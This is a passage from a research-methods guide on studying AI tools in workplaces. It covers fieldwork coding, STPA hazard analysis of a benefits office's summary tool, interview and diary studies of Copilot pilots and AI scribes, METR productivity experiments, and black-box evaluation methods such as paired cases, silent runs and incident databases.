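After three weeks the researchers have notes on 84 claims. They code the notes, which means attaching short labels to passages so that they can compare similar events from different days. They read all the notes once, label a few days' worth, and write a definition for each label. "Late document", for example, means a document added to the file after the tool wrote the summary. They merge labels that overlap, split those that cover too much, and relabel the earlier notes using the revised list. A second person codes some of the notes separately to test whether the definitions are clear.

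Researchers then group the labels and compare cases. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The researchers interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces and asked them to demonstrate the AI systems they used. The first pass of coding produced 102 labels, including one for excerpts in which workers could not influence or correct an output. For each system, the researchers then asked who made the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong. These questions drew attention to bank staff who had to explain loan refusals issued by software. The study used demonstrations rather than observations of real decisions, but this kind of comparison would work equally well on field notes.

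The study's original question also determines which codes become findings. Transcription errors and manual edits were among the most frequent codes in Huang and colleagues' data, but the researchers treated both as background because they were studying communication between doctors and patients. A safety study using the same notes could have made those two codes its main findings.

In the benefits office, the evening checks find 11 summaries with an omission that could have changed the decision. Officers caught six and missed five. The first two misses happened late on a busy Monday, and the team manager blames the queue. That is plausible, so the researchers look for cases that contradict it. Officer B missed an omitted letter on a quiet morning, and Officer A caught one while 22 claims were waiting. Overall, officers missed three of six omissions on busy shifts and two of five on quiet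 ones, so the queue doesn't explain much.

The order in which officers read the material fits the results better. Eight of the omissions were late documents. Officers who looked at the document list first caught five of them, and officers who started with the summary missed the other three. The remaining three were handwritten notes that the tool had skipped. Officers missed two and caught the third only because the claimant had telephoned.

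Eleven cases are too few to be conclusive, so the researchers discuss their account with the staff, without managers in the room. The officers mostly agree with it, but point out that the people who start with the list are those who trained before the tool arrived. Experience might therefore explain the difference just as well as reading order. The researchers could separate the two by asking newer officers to start with the list on copies of old claims. A clerk adds that the list sorts by document type by default, so a rule to "check the list first" might achieve very little.

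Staff may agree with the researchers' account because it is flattering or because they want the meeting to end, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Objections are often more useful because the researchers can check them.

### From an event to an unsafe control action

The researchers now know one way the office goes wrong. They can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from safety engineering, to find its causes and to look for other failures that nobody saw. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, map who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each of those actions could come about.

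A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as an eligible person going without money. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, the hazard is that the office decides claims without evidence it already holds. A control action is a decision or command that directs another part of the system, such as an officer's refusal. According to the handbook, it can be unsafe in four ways:

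| How the action is unsafe | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to take it | An officer does not ask for a medical letter that the claim needs |
| Someone takes it | An officer refuses a claim when an unread letter in the file proves eligibility |
| The timing or order is wrong | An officer decides before the claimant's deadline for sending evidence |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An officer leaves a payment suspended after the claimant has sent proof |

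The second row describes Officer B. A full entry has five parts: who acts (the officer), the type of unsafe action (taking it), the action itself (a refusal), the context (an unread letter in the file proves eligibility) and the hazard it leads to. The context must describe the actual situation, not what the officer believes. "The officer refuses a claim when she thinks the file is complete" would be a mistake, because her belief is a possible cause and belongs in the next step.

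Thomas (2024), in slides introducing STPA, illustrates that step with a spacecraft that crashes while landing. Vibration from the unfolding landing legs causes its computer to register a touchdown wrongly and shut off the thruster in mid-air. Officer B makes a similar mistake. The green tick means the tool has finished, but she takes it to mean the summary covers everything in the file. The clerk scanned the late letter correctly, and the tool accurately summarised the documents it had. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

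The constraint is the reverse of the unsafe action: an officer must not refuse a claim while the file holds relevant evidence that they have not read. To meet it, the office decides that the tool must write a new summary whenever a clerk adds a document. Until the new summary is ready, the tick disappears, the new document moves to the top of the screen, and the officer must open it before refusing the claim. Of the several options, telling officers to be more careful would be the cheapest, but it would leave the misleading tick on the screen. The new procedure would have dealt with all eight late documents but not the three handwritten notes, so clerks also begin typing a one-line description of each handwritten page.

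The researchers should then repeat the observation, because even a small change to a screen can affect decisions. In the UK triage study, the developer replaced eight time-based labels, such as "24-hour", with three descriptive ones ("urgent", "soon" and "routine"). Wilson and colleagues expected the share of patients at each level of urgency to stay roughly the same, but the shares shifted significantly before the algorithm had any influence on them.

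STPA and observation make up for each other's weaknesses. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so Officer B's mistake stays on the list even though the claimant could appeal. It does not estimate how often such mistakes happen. Observation gives some idea of frequency, but only for events that occur while someone is watching. In three weeks, nobody saw an officer decide before a claimant's deadline, but the table gives the researchers a reason to check whether the software allows it.

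De Troya and colleagues carried out an STPA of the Dutch welfare tool, which applies written benefit rules and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. In one of their scenarios, out-of-date personal data leads the tool to a wrong recommendation, and the caseworker approves it, perhaps because software that "implements the law" seems unlikely to be wrong. A civil society participant suggested that caseworkers may also feel pressure to agree with the tool because they may have to justify any disagreement in writing to quality-assurance staff. The researchers did not observe caseworkers, so these are possibilities that a field study could test. The city's records would not have settled the matter. When asked for error rates in a rights assessment, the city replied that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

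### Two years in a child-welfare agency

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a two-year ethnography of a private non-profit agency in the US Midwest that provided foster-care services for the state. The algorithms studied were scoring tools, much simpler than today's language models, but the study is a good example of combining observation with interviews.

One researcher observed 80 team meetings, which would total roughly 90 hours if they ran to schedule. Twenty-five were planning meetings from the first 45 days of a case, and 55 were later consultations about finding the child a permanent home. The observer took detailed notes, wrote down first impressions after each meeting and asked the team leader about anything unclear. The researchers then interviewed 20 staff about particular moments from the meetings, such as when someone was frustrated with a tool.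 They coded the interviews and used the meeting notes to add detail and look for discrepancies.

The main finding concerned CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a 104-item questionnaire designed to help people discuss a child's needs. An algorithm used the answers to recommend services, choose the level of foster home and calculate what the state paid foster parents. Foster parents received more money for children with higher recorded needs, and their pay fell when a child improved. Some therefore pressed for higher scores. Caseworkers often agreed, partly to keep children in stable homes, and new staff learned from colleagues how to raise scores without attracting attention.

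Staff sometimes raised scores to work around a real gap in CANS, which covered only the previous 30 days. One child became seriously unwell every holiday season, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care, so staff raised the scores in advance. But the practice also sent some children to therapy they did not necessarily need, and the agency's data stopped reflecting how children were doing. A test of the algorithm on those records could still have shown that it calculated every payment correctly.

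Saxena and Guha first describe the score changes as "gamification", then argue that "repair work" is a better term because staff were trying to make the tool work for families. A programme director rejected the idea of gaming and said staff bend the tool as they do any policy. The interpretation affects the remedy, because an agency might add audits if it sees the changes as cheating, but stop tying pay to a mental-health score if it sees them as repair.

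Staff were much happier with a second tool, 7ei, which the agency had built itself. Teams used it to discuss and score seven aspects of a child's trauma and support, and tracked the scores over time. Staff credited it with better outcomes in some cases. But the agency had also paid for training, expert supervision and special meetings, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of this other support.

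There is strong evidence of how staff talked and reasoned about CANS, since the same complaints came up in meetings and interviews. The evidence of how scores changed in practice is weaker. The researcher watched meetings rather than the conversations in which caseworkers and foster parents filled in the questionnaire, and the interviews focused on experienced staff in an agency where most case managers left within two years.

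### Three studies of breast cancer care

The child-welfare researchers began their fieldwork after the algorithms were in place. By contrast, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield could compare work with and without software in *Holding AI to Account* (2022) because they drew on three earlier field studies at different stages of breast cancer care. All three studies used a form of ethnography that describes, moment by moment, how people do their work and make it understandable to colleagues.

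In one study, researchers watched radiologists read mammograms for the UK screening programme. Two radiologists assessed each case. They compared two views of the breast, used a magnifying glass and measured features with their fingers. The first radiologist wrote a recommendation and a short comment on a form, so the second could see what the first had thought important.

Another study observed the meetings where specialists planned treatment. The clinician in charge gave the patient's history, a radiologist showed the images, a pathologist reported on the tissue, and the group decided on the next step. Nurses and administrative staff added details and corrected the record. Anyone with relevant knowledge might have to explain a surprising result.

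The remaining study followed a trial of prototype software designed to replace the first radiologist. The software marked suspicious areas on the mammogram but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to supply their own from experience. One dismissed a mark as a flaw in the image, adding that the computer often marked things along the edge of the film. Procter and colleagues call this accumulated experience a "biography" of the system. They warn that it was likely to be partial and inaccurate, because the radiologists had built it without knowing how the software worked.

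A radiologist who has seen an AI system make twenty false marks near the edge of the film may dismiss the next one there, which may be the right decision or may miss a tumour. Researchers can discover this habit by watching radiologists reason, but they need confirmed diagnoses to find out how often it causes errors.

The prototype produced many false marks, did not improve results in real-world settings and never came into use. Its performance is now only of historical interest. Procter and colleagues argue that even software as accurate as a radiologist should give reasons for its output, because the clinician must still justify the decision to others. The trial can't establish that, since it involved a much weaker tool. The comparison with ordinary screening does show that the radiologists lost a colleague's written reasons. The benefits researchers could make a similar comparison by observing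 an office that still works without summaries.

### AI scribes in the consulting room

Huang and colleagues did fieldwork on AI scribes between September and November 2024. Like the council's summary tool, these scribes draft text for a professional to approve. Fourteen of the 17 doctors described notes that left out things nobody had said aloud. One doctor had discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Neither mentioned the cancer because both knew about it, and it didn't appear in the note. The scribes also added things, such as listing heartburn as the main diagnosis when a patient had only mentioned it in passing.

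Doctors changed how they worked in response. Some described their examinations aloud so that the scribe would record them, and many thought this helped patients understand what was happening. When patients pointed to where it hurt, doctors had to name the body part for the microphone. But doctors did not want to say some findings in front of a patient. One doctor told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, and only later added to the note that it was large, fixed and concerning.

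These examples show how omissions arise, but not how often. The reported findings came mostly from interviews, and the doctors had volunteered and were mostly satisfied with their scribes. To protect patients' confidentiality, the researchers left the scribes' drafts out of their analysis, so they did not systematically compare the drafts with the consultations. The doctors could not always make the comparison either. One could not tell whether the scribe had invented a statement in a draft or the patient had said it and the doctor had not heard.

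## What can interviews and diaries establish, and when do they mislead?

An observer in the benefits office can watch a handful of officers for three weeks. With interviews and diaries, researchers can reach many more people, including those who would refuse an observer, and can ask about events from before the study began. But the researchers then depend on what workers noticed, remember and are willing to say.

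In a *semi-structured interview*, the researcher brings a list of topics but words the questions freely and follows up on anything unexpected. This suits problems that nobody anticipated, but the answers are hard to count because two people may have answered slightly different questions. In a *diary study*, workers record events soon after they happen, usually on a short form, for a week or more. Diaries rely less on memory than interviews do, but they take effort, and people probably skip entries on their busiest days, when they may check AI output least. A form that asks workers whether they checked the output may also prompt them to check it, as an observer's questions may.

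### Asking about one event

Suppose a researcher wants to know how social workers in the council office check the AI's draft summaries. A weak question would be "Do you check the summaries before you sign them?" Almost everyone will say yes, because checking is part of the job and saying no would admit bad practice. "Check" could also mean anything from comparing the draft with handwritten notes to looking for typing errors. The social worker also has to generalise over dozens of drafts, and she may well describe what she intends to do rather than what she does.

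Researchers can ask a stronger question by using the *critical incident technique*, which the psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954. They ask about one recent event, its circumstances and its consequences: "Think of the last summary you signed. When was that, and what else was waiting? What did you have open besides the draft? What did you change? What happened to the summary next?" The social worker might answer that she signed it at about half past five on Tuesday with only the draft on her screen, that she corrected the client's surname, and that the panel used the summary on Thursday.

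The social worker has now described a hurried check without having to call it hurried. The researcher can test her account by looking up when she signed, comparing the draft with the final text and asking the panel what it decided. A general answer such as "yes, I always check" could not be checked against records in this way. If 30 social workers answer the same question, the researcher can also count how many said they had their notes open, although 30 answers give only a rough proportion.

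What people report also depends on which event the interviewer asks about. If asked about "the last summary you signed", they mostly describe ordinary cases in which nothing went wrong. Asking about "the last time a summary was wrong" produces detailed accounts of errors, but only errors that somebody noticed, so a researcher can't calculate an error rate from them.

### Errors that social workers caught

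The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body concerned with AI and society, studied real tools much like the council's in its *Transcribing trust* project. It asked why councils adopt AI transcription, how social workers use it and whether they change their care work to suit it. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

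Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, summarises the study it published in February 2026 in *Scribe and prejudice*. The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and many said the tools freed up time for the people in their care. They also described serious errors they had caught, from "gibberish" around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. Checking a transcript or summary took some of them a few minutes and others hours.

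The reports of fabrication are credible partly because they came from people who liked the tools and had little reason to exaggerate the faults. A single reliable account is enough to show that a tool can invent a suicide risk in real use. It is less clear whether such inventions reached official records. Parker describes errors that social workers caught, whereas CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian policy charity, refers to false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. An error is a near miss if the social worker deletes it before signing, but a joint failure of the tool and the social worker if it stays in the signed record.

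The study can't give an error rate because that would require knowing how many drafts the social workers had produced and how many contained errors, including those nobody caught. Differences in how carefully they checked the drafts make the problem worse. Suppose two social workers each receive 100 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error. One compares every draft with her notes and finds eight of the errors, while the other skims and finds one. In interviews, the careful worker will describe the tool as unreliable and the hurried one will describe it as good. A council that counted complaints would therefore focus on the careful worker's team, even though she signed two records with serious errors and the hurried worker signed nine.

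There is no baseline for human error either. Parker accepts that responsible use of the tools might produce records as good as, or better than, the notes of an overstretched social worker. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of recordings with both kinds of record. Researchers at the University of Oxford have a similar study in general practice, in which they plan to observe doctors using AI scribes, interview doctors and patients, and compare the doctors' own notes with the AI's.

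### A week of diaries in a government department

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the UK's Department for Business and Trade, relied mainly on diaries. From October to December 2024, the department gave 1,000 staff members licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. About 70% of the licence holders had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random.

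The evaluators asked licence holders to log every task for which they used Copilot during one week in November. The form covered how long the task took, how long it would have taken without Copilot, whether the person used and checked the output, and what they changed by hand. They received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, describing 1,424 uses. They also spoke to 19 people in interviews and a focus group, 13 with licences and six without, and ran 11 observed sessions because they were concerned that self-reports might be biased.

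Some of the diary questions revealed that many people who generated an image with Copilot had not used it, or had made it only because they had Copilot. When the evaluators counted the time spent on those images as extra work, their estimate changed from a saving of an hour and a half per image to a loss of half an hour. A general question such as "Does Copilot save you time?" would probably have missed this.

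The question about fabrication was weaker. The evaluators asked people to look back over the whole pilot and say whether they had met "any false or misleading information presented as fact". 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% didn't know. Another 22% left the question blank, and 3% had not used Copilot.

The 22% is the share of people who reported fabrications, not the share of outputs that contained them, so someone who came across one false statement counts the same as someone who came across twenty. The 43% who said no must include people whose outputs were accurate, but may also include people who believed something false. Amount of use also matters, because interviewees who used Copilot less tended to report fewer fabrications. A better question, asked after each task, might have been "Was anything in this output false, and how did you find out?" The evaluators could then have separated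 people who looked and found nothing from those who never looked.

The answers about checking are similarly ambiguous. For 51% of emails and 48% of meeting transcripts or summaries, people said that checking took less time than it would have without Copilot. The drafts may have had fewer errors, or people may have read them less carefully, which would be bad for safety. The published chart also groups people who did not check with people who found the comparison meaningless, so readers can't tell how often people skipped checking.

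In the observed sessions, participants shared their screens and thought aloud while working on invented tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A second evaluator scored their work without knowing who had used Copilot. The diary savings below are averages for the most similar type of task, corrected for unused outputs and extra work.

| Task | Saving in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without (out of 5) |
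|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 36 min | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 48 min | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 12 min | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |

Diaries and observation gave different results for Excel and slides. People who kept diaries reported saving time on data analysis, but the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate than their colleagues. With slides, the diaries showed no time saved, while the observed users finished nearly eight minutes sooner and produced much worse work. The Excel result matters more for safety because people expressed satisfaction in at least 74% of the diary entries on data analysis, and they may have been happy with figures that an independent marker would have rejected.

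The department concludes that the observed sessions showed similar trends to the diaries and suggests that bias had only a small effect on the time savings. That seems too generous, because the two methods gave different results for two of the four tasks. But each group in the sessions had only two or three people, so one slow Excel user could have changed the result. Diary keepers also chose which tasks to give Copilot, and may have chosen the kinds of analysis it did well. The sessions are a good reason to doubt the diary figure for data analysis, but they involved too few people to replace it.

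### A bigger survey with the same weakness

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) had a much larger comparison group, with survey responses from 2,535 staff without licences. The department gave out 3,549 licences between October 2024 and March 2025, surveyed 1,716 licence holders and interviewed 19 users. Managers and colleagues had often encouraged people to apply, so licence holders tended to be keener on AI than other staff. Surveying the comparison group let the evaluators adjust for this and for age, grade and type of job. They estimated that Copilot saved users an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

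Every outcome was still self-reported, and the evaluators say some users may have given favourable answers because they wanted to keep their licences. Adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimate from 11 minutes to 19, but this adjustment relied on memory. The evaluators asked people who had already begun using Copilot how interested they had been beforehand, and they acknowledge that the trial may have affected those memories.

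The survey is weaker evidence about safety than its size suggests. Although 85% of the licence holders rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good, the evaluators did not compare the notes with the meetings. One interviewee said, "I barely have to update the notes," which could mean that the notes were accurate or that the interviewee had hardly checked them. The Department for Business and Trade's sample of 11 sessions was very small, but someone other than the user judged the work.

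### Believing that AI saves time

To estimate how much time AI saved, a worker has to imagine doing the same task without it. Researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how well people do this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 16 software developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

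Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use it. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developer would believe it took 48.

The measured times were themselves self-reported. Developers logged how long they spent on each task, and the researchers had screen recordings of many tasks as a check. The researchers didn't need anyone's opinion of how long a task *would* have taken, because random assignment gave them comparable tasks done without AI. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged the difference AI made. So "I spent an hour on this report" deserves more trust than "it would have taken me three hours without Copilot".

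Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which could have made it feel faster. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

The measured slowdown is out of date. It came from a small group using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well, and the plausible range ran from 2% to 39%. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits about 4% faster, although both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks developers had probably gained more than these figures suggest, because 30% to 50% of them said they had kept tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that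 would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR discovered this bias largely by asking the participants, so self-report can help reveal flaws in an experiment.

The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both could be true, since AI might quickly build a dashboard that hardly matters to the project. But some claims were probably inflated. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

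These studies measured productivity, and people might judge risk better or worse than speed. Still, to answer "Has the AI made you less careful?", people also have to guess how careful they would have been without it. A researcher would learn more from asking what the person opened, read and changed the last time they used the tool.

### What only the worker can explain

Researchers can learn some things about safety only by asking people, such as why someone didn't check an output. Users at the Department for Business and Trade explained that they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. That is sensible unless someone later asks for the output. At the Department for Work and Pensions, people trusted Copilot more on familiar material because they could recognise its mistakes. But people catching up after an absence especially valued its summaries, and they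 are poorly placed to notice mistakes in them. A researcher can see this risk even if nobody has made an error. Interviews can also reveal how people supervise AI agents, or whether they feel their own skills fading.

Near misses can disappear from the records. When a social worker deletes the tool's false report of suicidal thoughts from a draft, the signed document shows no trace of it. Unless the council keeps the drafts, her memory may be the only evidence of the error.

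People's fears also affect how they use a system. One team leader told the Ada Lovelace researchers that managers might later use the time saved to increase caseloads, which would leave less time for checking. At the Department for Business and Trade, some users avoided Copilot for work it could have handled safely because they were unsure what counted as sensitive. A colleague without a licence wondered whether Copilot was always listening.

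Interviews can also uncover practices that nobody wrote down. Parker reports that some social workers dictated notes to their transcription tools between appointments or left them running in internal meetings, while others chose not to use them with certain families. A pilot that tested the tools only on planned visits would have missed all of this. Parker also warns of "shadow use", in which staff use general-purpose products that a council is less likely to evaluate.

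Even so, people leave things out of interviews. None of the users interviewed at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned adding the department's disclaimer to work done with AI, but some participants in the observed sessions did add it. The interviewed users also didn't mention using Copilot in ways that broke the department's policies, but the interviewers worked for the department, so this is weak evidence that everyone followed the rules. The evaluators also used Copilot to record and transcribe the interviews, although someone took detailed notes. An outside interviewer who promised anonymity would probably have heard more about rule-breaking, especially if they asked what people do when the approved tool can't handle a task.

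## Which methods work when the system's internals cannot be inspected?

Researchers can observe and interview staff without access to the AI system. To find out what the system contributes to a mistake, they need some access to it, and how much they get limits what they can conclude.

### Levels of access

Suppose a researcher asks to study the council's summary tool. If the council shares only *finished work*, the signed summaries in clients' files, the researcher cannot tell which words came from the tool. If it also shares the recordings and the unedited drafts, the researcher sees *inputs and outputs* and can spot a draft that leaves out a fall mentioned in the recording. With a test account, the researcher can also *choose inputs*, for instance by submitting the same visit twice with one detail changed.

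*Logs and written reasoning* show some of what happened between the input and the output. Logs might record which files the tool opened and which version ran. Many recent models also generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the vendor may or may not disclose it. A council almost never gets to see the system's *internals*.

Some outside evaluators can now read a model's written reasoning. For a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had remote access to the model's raw chain of thought, along with OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

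Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call full access to the internals "white-box" and partial access "grey-box". They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, internal test results and details of how an organisation uses the system. A council holds some of this material, such as its template settings and staff training slides.

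The following methods need no internals.

| Method | Access needed | Claim it can support | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired cases | Choosing inputs | Changing this detail changes the output | Why the model responds to the detail, and what staff do with the output |
| Repeats | Choosing inputs | How much the output varies for one case | Errors that occur every time |
| Silent run | Inputs and outputs for live cases | How accurate the system is on current cases | How people would use the output |
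| Version comparison | Outputs or finished work, and the date of the update | Results changed after the update | Other changes at the same time |
| Incident reports | Accounts from users or the press | This kind of failure happens | How often it happens, and failures nobody noticed |
| Reconstruction | Logs, transcripts and testimony | What happened in one incident, and in what order | Why the model tends to behave that way |

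### Changing one detail

In a paired-case test, a researcher copies a real case, changes one detail, and submits both versions with the same settings. Each version goes into a fresh session so that nothing carries over. Someone who doesn't know which version each output came from then scores the outputs.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the gender in the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, then generated summaries of both versions with two models released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries focused more on men's health problems and more often downplayed women's needs. Both models are now old, but the contrast between them is a good reason for a council to test its own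 product rather than rely on results for another.

Suppose a researcher has 200 old visit transcripts that each mention a fall. She makes a male and a female version of each transcript and runs all 400 through the council's tool. She then masks the names and pronouns in the summaries, so that a colleague can mark whether each one mentions the fall without knowing which version it came from.

| Result | Pairs |
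|---|---|
| Both summaries mention the fall | 150 |
| Only the man's summary mentions it | 24 |
| Only the woman's summary mentions it | 6 |
| Neither summary mentions it | 20 |

The tool kept the fall in 174 of the men's summaries (87%) and 156 of the women's (78%). The evidence about gender comes from the 30 pairs in which only one summary kept it. That was the man's summary in 24 pairs and the woman's in 6. If gender made no difference, those pairs would split roughly 15 to 15, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen only about once in 700 tests.

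Some of those 30 pairs would have differed anyway, because the tool can give different answers to the same input. To check, the researcher submits all 200 male versions a second time and finds that 12 summaries change, six in each direction. This random variation favours men and women about equally, so it mostly cancels out and the nine-point gap remains. But the researcher can't tell whether any particular woman's summary omits the fall because of her gender.

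The record must also be believable after the swap. A man's file that mentions a hysterectomy might produce an odd summary for reasons unrelated to bias, so the researcher would have to drop or edit such cases.

Paired cases can also test whether the tool keeps details that *should* matter. If it turns both "manages the stairs most days" and "manages the stairs every day" into "manages stairs independently", it is discarding a distinction that the care panel needs.

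### Repeating the same case

In a repeat test, an evaluator submits the same case many times, changing nothing, to measure how much the output varies. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that people who monitor AI ignore this kind of uncertainty.

Even 20 runs give only a rough estimate. If the council's tool mentions the fall in 14 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

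Finding rare errors takes many more runs. An error that occurs once in 50 runs has only an 18% chance of appearing in ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). As a rule of thumb, after *n* runs without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. So 300 runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of 1%, and this result applies only to that one recording.

Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy, because a tool that leaves out the fall every time would get a perfect score on a repeat test.

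### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the system processes live cases but staff do not see its outputs. The council's social workers would write their own summaries as usual while the tool drafted another from each recording. A wrong draft could not affect anyone's care, and a researcher would compare the two summaries later.

*The silent trial*, published in 2022, describes how this caught a serious failure. Researchers had built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen infant with a blockage above one without, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.90 during development but only 0.50 on new patients. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed.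 After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further groups of patients. The researchers could detect the failure from the model's outputs, but fixing it required the ability to change the model.

Hospitals still use the method. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that began in shadow mode in the UK's National Health Service. Reviewers examined its outputs afterwards and used the results to choose settings and prepare safety documents. Radiologists never saw the outputs during this phase, which protected patients because no one could defer to the software. It also meant the phase could not show whether radiologists would defer to the software once they saw its outputs. A silent run therefore can't measure failures that arise when people and software work together.

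Readers of a silent trial should also check exactly what the researchers hid, and from whom. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers use varying terms for these trials, describe them inconsistently and have no formal guidance to follow.

Researchers also need to decide beforehand what to do if the tool detects a danger that staff have missed. Withholding the warning would preserve the comparison, but someone could get hurt. One option is for a professional outside the care team to review urgent warnings the same day.

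AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, are harder to run silently. If an agent would normally email a supplier but the office blocks the message, no reply arrives, and the rest of the task no longer resembles real work.

### Before and after an update

Vendors change their products while people are using them. Participants in the NIST workshops said they struggled to keep up with rapid releases and to check new features against their policies before the features went live. But an update also lets researchers compare two versions in the same workplace.

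Suppose social workers at one office make serious corrections to 8% of drafts in the six weeks before an update and 12% in the six weeks after. Over the same period, a second office that kept the old version goes from 8% to 11%, perhaps because winter brought more complicated visits. If the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the update accounts for only one percentage point of the first office's four-point increase.

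People may correct more because the drafts are worse or because they are reading more carefully. The council can tell these apart by keeping 50 old recordings, with permission, and running them through both versions of the system. If it reruns them every week, it may also detect updates the vendor hasn't announced.

Interface changes can also mislead researchers. In the UK triage study, researchers using a simple before-and-after comparison could easily have mistaken a shift that followed the change of urgency labels for an effect of the algorithm.

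### What 1,256 incidents can show

Incident reports cover events that happened when no researcher was present. A good workplace report includes the input, the output, the system's version and settings, what the person did next, and how someone noticed the problem. Reports should also cover near misses.

Public incident databases contain much less information, because people contribute voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to security flaws, and one said that incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage.

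*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* shows what researchers can do with such a database and how much depends on their choices. The study began with all 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025 and their 6,163 news reports. The researchers used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to classify which incidents had happened at work, which left 286.

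To check these decisions, two researchers separately classified the same 100 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The researchers scored 0.79 with each other. GPT-5 scored 0.66 against the labels they settled on, so they rewrote its instructions to address its mistakes, and it then scored 0.85. That figure is probably too high, because they tested the new instructions on the same incidents they had used to correct them.

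Next, the model identified 214 incidents that involved any of 171 computer-based tasks, such as gathering legal research. The researchers had surveyed 202 workers about how they wanted AI to perform these tasks, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as "practical" and "imaginative". For each incident, the model judged from the news reports whether the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. By this test, a mismatch with workers' preferences contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents (84%).

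In one case, a South African legal team's AI tool produced non-existent case law for an urgent court filing. Lawyers wanted practical AI for this kind of research, but the study classes the tools that invented references as imaginative.

The 84% figure is less informative than it looks, because the most common mismatch was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", and a precise AI would have made few errors. The study therefore largely found that many incidents would not have happened if the AI had been right. The model also had to infer a hypothetical outcome from a news story, which would be hard for a careful human reader too.

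The study attributes 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices. This is an inference from a survey of 197 developers who did not build the products involved, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test in particular companies.

The study also cannot show how often AI fails at work, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures never reached the news. The researchers acknowledge that the database mostly covers newsworthy harms in the US. For instance, they found almost no incidents caused by overly polite AI, but warn that such harms may be slow to surface and may not interest journalists. For a council or law firm, the database is most useful as a list of failures to test for.

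### Reconstructing an incident from its records

After a serious incident, investigators can reconstruct what happened from the records. They preserve the logs before anyone changes them, put events in order, match each action to a person or an AI agent, and interview those involved. They then look for gaps in the records and for evidence against their preferred explanation.

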